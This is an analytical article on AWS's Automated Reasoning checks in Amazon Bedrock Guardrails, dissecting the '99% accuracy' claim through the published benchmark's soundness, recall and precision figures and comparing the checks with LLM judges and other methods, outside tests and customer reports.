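In the paper, a check took 5 to 15 seconds on average because of the three language model calls. AWS warns that policy models with more variables take longer. Three rounds of rewriting require four checks, so at those speeds a customer would wait 20 to 60 seconds, plus the time the model takes to rewrite its answer.

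## What the 99% accuracy claim measures

AWS first claimed in August 2025, in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, that the checks deliver "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS's launch blog used the wording "up to 99% verification accuracy", and in February 2026 Cook told Werner Vogels that the feature "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". AWS repeated its original wording almost unchanged in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. None of these sources defines accuracy, describes a test or explains what "up to" allows for.

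Read literally, the claim means that the checks recognise up to 99 of every 100 correct answers. The detailed results that An and colleagues published instead report a soundness of 99.4%, meaning that 0.6% of all decisions, including decisions to reject, were false approvals. In the same test, the checks recognised 14.9% of the correct answers.

AWS hasn't said that the advertised figure and the soundness figure are the same measurement. It announced the 99% figure three months before the first version of the preprint by Bayless and colleagues appeared, so the figure may come from another test. Cook told VentureBeat in August 2025 that some customers had let AWS review their data, and that the tool had performed about as well as people with the rule book in front of them. The article includes no numbers for this comparison.

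### The benchmark

An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions about long documents, in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They used 391 questions about 59 documents, including the 14 unanswerable ones. Human annotators had answered the other 377.

Testing a checker also requires wrong answers, which the team made by mechanically editing the correct ones. Deleting a necessary condition produced 56 answers that should be SATISFIABLE. Contradicting the original, for instance by changing "yes" to "no" and keeping the conditions, produced 112 that should be INVALID. Merging contradictory answers produced four that should be IMPOSSIBLE. The resulting set had 563 question-answer pairs, 377 correct and 186 incorrect.

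The team used unvetted policy models. Because language models can respond differently each time, it ran every pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. These are the results when all three translations had to agree:

| | VALID | Any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

The same four numbers give very different impressions depending on how one combines them:

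| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Share of all decisions that are not false approvals | 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4% |
| Precision | Share of VALID verdicts that are right | 169/179 = 94.4% |
| Recall | Share of correct answers that receive a VALID verdict | 169/1,131 = 14.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | 717/1,689 = 42% |

About one in 18 VALID verdicts was wrong. Accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42%, below the 67% a program would get on this test by approving everything.

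### Why soundness comes out so high

In logic, a sound procedure never proves anything that doesn't follow from its premises. An and colleagues borrow the term for a measured rate that allows for errors. A checker that rejects every answer has a soundness of 100%, because it never approves anything falsely. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall.

An older claim has a similar problem. According to VentureBeat, AWS said at the preview that the checks could catch nearly 100% of hallucinations. On the benchmark, the checks withheld a VALID result from 548 of the 558 answers that should not have received one (98.2%), but a checker that rejected every answer would score 100% on this measure.

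Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the benchmark's answers were not correct. Suppose a company's chatbot is wrong only 10% of the time, and the checks still approve 14.9% of correct answers and 1.8% of the others. Out of 10,000 answers, they would approve about 1,345 of the 9,000 correct ones and 18 of the 1,000 wrong ones. Soundness would rise to 99.8% and precision to 98.7%, although the checks would be no better. If the chatbot were wrong more than about 56% of the time, soundness would drop below 99%.

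In this example, the checks would not return VALID for about 8,640 answers, and 89% of those would be correct, compared with 90% of all answers before checking. So the company could learn almost nothing about whether an answer is wrong just from the lack of a VALID verdict. An INVALID verdict may well be more informative, but the published results don't separate INVALID from the other verdicts.

### Comparison with other methods

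An and colleagues ran the same test on several other methods. The most important is the language model judge, which reads the document, the question and the answer and decides whether the answer is valid. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and tried it with three calls that all had to agree, and with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length first. They also tested LINC, a research system that translates text into logic and passes it to a theorem prover, and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several responses from a language model. The last column shows soundness recalculated for a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time.

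| Method | Soundness | Recall | Precision | False approvals | Soundness at 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, three of three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% | 10 | 99.8% |
| Checks, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 93.2% | 14 | 99.7% |
| Checks, single translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% | 27 | 99.5% |
| Judge, three calls agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% | 30 | 99.5% |
| Judge, extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% | 49 | 99.1% |
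| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 98.7% | 1 | 99.98% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 118 | 97.9% |

AWS aimed for soundness of at least 99% and used recall as the tie-breaker. Only the Automated Reasoning checks and LINC reached that target, and LINC failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases. SelfCheckGPT had the highest ordinary accuracy, 83.8%, but made almost 12 times as many false approvals as the strictest version of the checks.

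Requiring three translations to agree cut false approvals from 27 to 10. It also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169, so some of the improvement came simply from approving less. Randomly discarding the single-translation version's approvals to reach the same total of 179 would have left about 14 false approvals, only about four more than requiring agreement did, and soundness would have been 99.2%.

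If the judge used extended thinking and kept a random third of its approvals, its soundness would also rise to just over 99%. Its recall would be 18%, which is higher than the checks achieved. Nobody would run a guardrail like this, but it would rank first under AWS's own rule.

If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, all the judges exceed 99% without the lottery. Per 10,000 answers, the judge with extended thinking would approve about 3,600 more correct answers than the checks, but also 70 more wrong ones. The choice depends on whether one false approval harms the company more than about 50 withheld approvals of correct answers, as it might for a bank. The checks also return the rules behind each verdict, which an auditor can verify independently, while a judge's explanation offers no such guarantee.

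### AWS's case for low recall

An and colleagues argue that low recall is acceptable in regulated industries. If a chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for 0% interest, it causes harm at scale. If the checks withhold approval from a correct answer, a language model can revise it or a support agent can take over. An and colleagues prefer soundness to precision because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a false approval. In *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, Cook (2025) says a key feature of automated reasoning is that it returns "I don't know" when it can't prove an answer valid.

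This makes sense for a company that would otherwise have a person read every answer. On the benchmark, the checks would have spared that person from reading 179 of 1,689 answers, but would have let ten errors through. It makes less sense for a company that wants its chatbot to work unsupervised, because almost nine in ten answers would need more work. Revising the answers helps only somewhat. After ten rounds, less than a quarter of the benchmark answers were VALID. Vetting the policy model may help more. In the small airline study, it raised recall from 25% to 45.5%.

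Precision, not soundness, is also the right measure for a customer who receives an approved answer, because it measures how likely that answer is to be right.

People who review the withheld answers may also approve them too readily. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) discusses the AWS system in the context of AI-written code. He objects that people must still step in for a significant share of cases that fail verification without being clearly wrong, and that developers tend to accept whatever they are offered. Support agents could fall into the same habit if most of the withheld answers they see turn out to be correct.

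### How much the benchmark can establish

Ten false approvals is a small number to base a 99% claim on. If all 1,689 decisions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for soundness would run from about 98.9% to 99.7%. But each pair appears three times, so the ten false approvals could come from as few as four pairs. Pairs about the same document also share its rules. The decisions are therefore not independent, so the true interval is wider, and the data don't rule out a soundness below 99%.

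Another weakness is that 172 of the 186 answers that should have failed came from mechanical changes to correct ones, such as turning "yes" into "no". An and colleagues say that these may not fully capture the errors real language models make. A chatbot might instead misread an exception or invent a fact about the customer's case. The recalculations for a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time also assume that the edited answers resemble real errors.

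Outsiders can't rerun the test, because AWS hasn't published its version of the dataset. All but one of the paper's authors list AWS as an affiliation, and the team wrote the prompt for the competing judge. That prompt is public, though, and includes definitions and examples of each verdict.

The comparison used unvetted policy models, and the checks would probably do better with rules that a customer had carefully corrected. The judges ran on models from 2025. Newer models should be better judges, but they should also be better translators, and An and colleagues expect the checks to improve with them.

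### Tests by others

Nobody outside AWS appears to have published a benchmark of the checks. The closest thing is a trial by the consulting firm tecRacer, *The cure?* (2025), which used a fictional insurer that covers damage by mythical creatures. Its policy covers at most 50 zombies per incident. In one test, a client with 51 zombies asked about basic insurance and was told it didn't cover them. One run of the checks returned VALID and another returned TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. tecRacer describes the two inputs as identical, but the printed questions differ by a typo ("hold" and "held").

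In another of its examples, a more worrying one, the answer promised cover for five vampires and ten zombies in the same place. The policy forbids vampires and zombies in the same coverage area and covers at most four vampires per household, so the answer appears to be INVALID, but the checks returned SATISFIABLE. An application that shows SATISFIABLE answers with a caveat would have shown users a promise that breaks two rules, although the result was not a false approval.

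Research on similar systems supports the general approach of having a language model extract the facts and a solver apply the rules. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), an IBM team used this method to calculate airline baggage fees. Three larger open-weight models got 94% to 100% of the cases right, compared with at most 38% when they reasoned from the policy in their prompt themselves. On income tax, all four models tested scored 31% with the solver. The identical scores suggest that the fault was in the translated rules, which all four shared. On workplace conduct, the solver gave no consistent advantage, because the difficult part was judging the situation.

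*PolicyGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score 30.8 points higher than that of the best prompting method at identifying contracts that break company policy. F1 combines precision and recall. Part of the gain came from making the policies more explicit, which raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4% in a comparison where a language model still made the final decision.

Neither team tested AWS's product. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026), of AWS, did use it in *VERAFI* to generate rules for a financial assistant, which then answered 94.7% of questions correctly. But they put the rules in the assistant's prompt, and no solver checked the answers. The rules added 4.3 percentage points, while most of the improvement over the baseline came from giving the assistant tools such as a calculator.

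### Outside reactions and the "first and only" claim

At the preview in December 2024, AWS called itself the "first and only major cloud provider" to integrate automated reasoning into its generative AI offerings. An and colleagues claim more narrowly that the checks are the first commercial product from a major cloud provider to put automated reasoning into a guardrail. None of the competitors that Cook or VentureBeat name is a counterexample. Kognitos, Imandra and others sell products that combine logic with AI, but they are not major cloud providers. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a theorem prover for mathematics and is not a guardrail. The claim to be first therefore seems plausible with all its qualifications, but it is not evidence of how well the product works.

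In ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, Leonid Feinberg, who runs the AI company Verax AI, disputed that the checks were new. He said that Guardrails AI and Nvidia NeMo had taken similar steps and that such tools had limited impact. The article doesn't cover whether either product uses a solver, which is the part AWS presents as new.

Peter van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, considered the feature original and useful for narrow domains with known rules, but no "silver bullet". He also wondered why a company wouldn't just give the rules to the chatbot. An and colleagues later tested a similar idea by giving the extracted rules to the three-call judge. With the rules in place of the document, the judge's soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9% and its recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. With both the rules and the document, its soundness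 was 97.6% and its recall was 34.2%.

### What customers report

The customer stories in AWS's April 2026 post *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* report savings of time and effort but no error rates.

Amazon Logistics uses the checks to review proposals for electric vehicle charging points. A review used to take an engineer about eight hours and now takes minutes. A language model first extracts the technical details from each proposal, so the checks could approve a design based on a number the model misread. Engineers still make the final decision.

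Lucid Motors, a carmaker, cut the time needed to produce a financial forecast from weeks to less than a minute. The speedup comes from the forecasting software. The checks test whether the output follows predefined financial rules, so a forecast can pass them and still be wrong about next quarter's sales.

First Education & Technology Group (FETG) checks an AI tutor's replies against ten rules on data protection and student safety. It reports that setting up rules takes up to 80% less effort and that response time fell from 8–13 seconds to 1.5 seconds. The post doesn't reconcile this response time with the 5 to 15 seconds that An and colleagues give for an average check. Student safety rules may also depend on context and intent, much like those in the workplace conduct test, where Nair and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a solver.

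Amazon Logistics is part of Amazon, and the consulting firm PwC, AWS's launch partner for the checks, worked on the other two projects.
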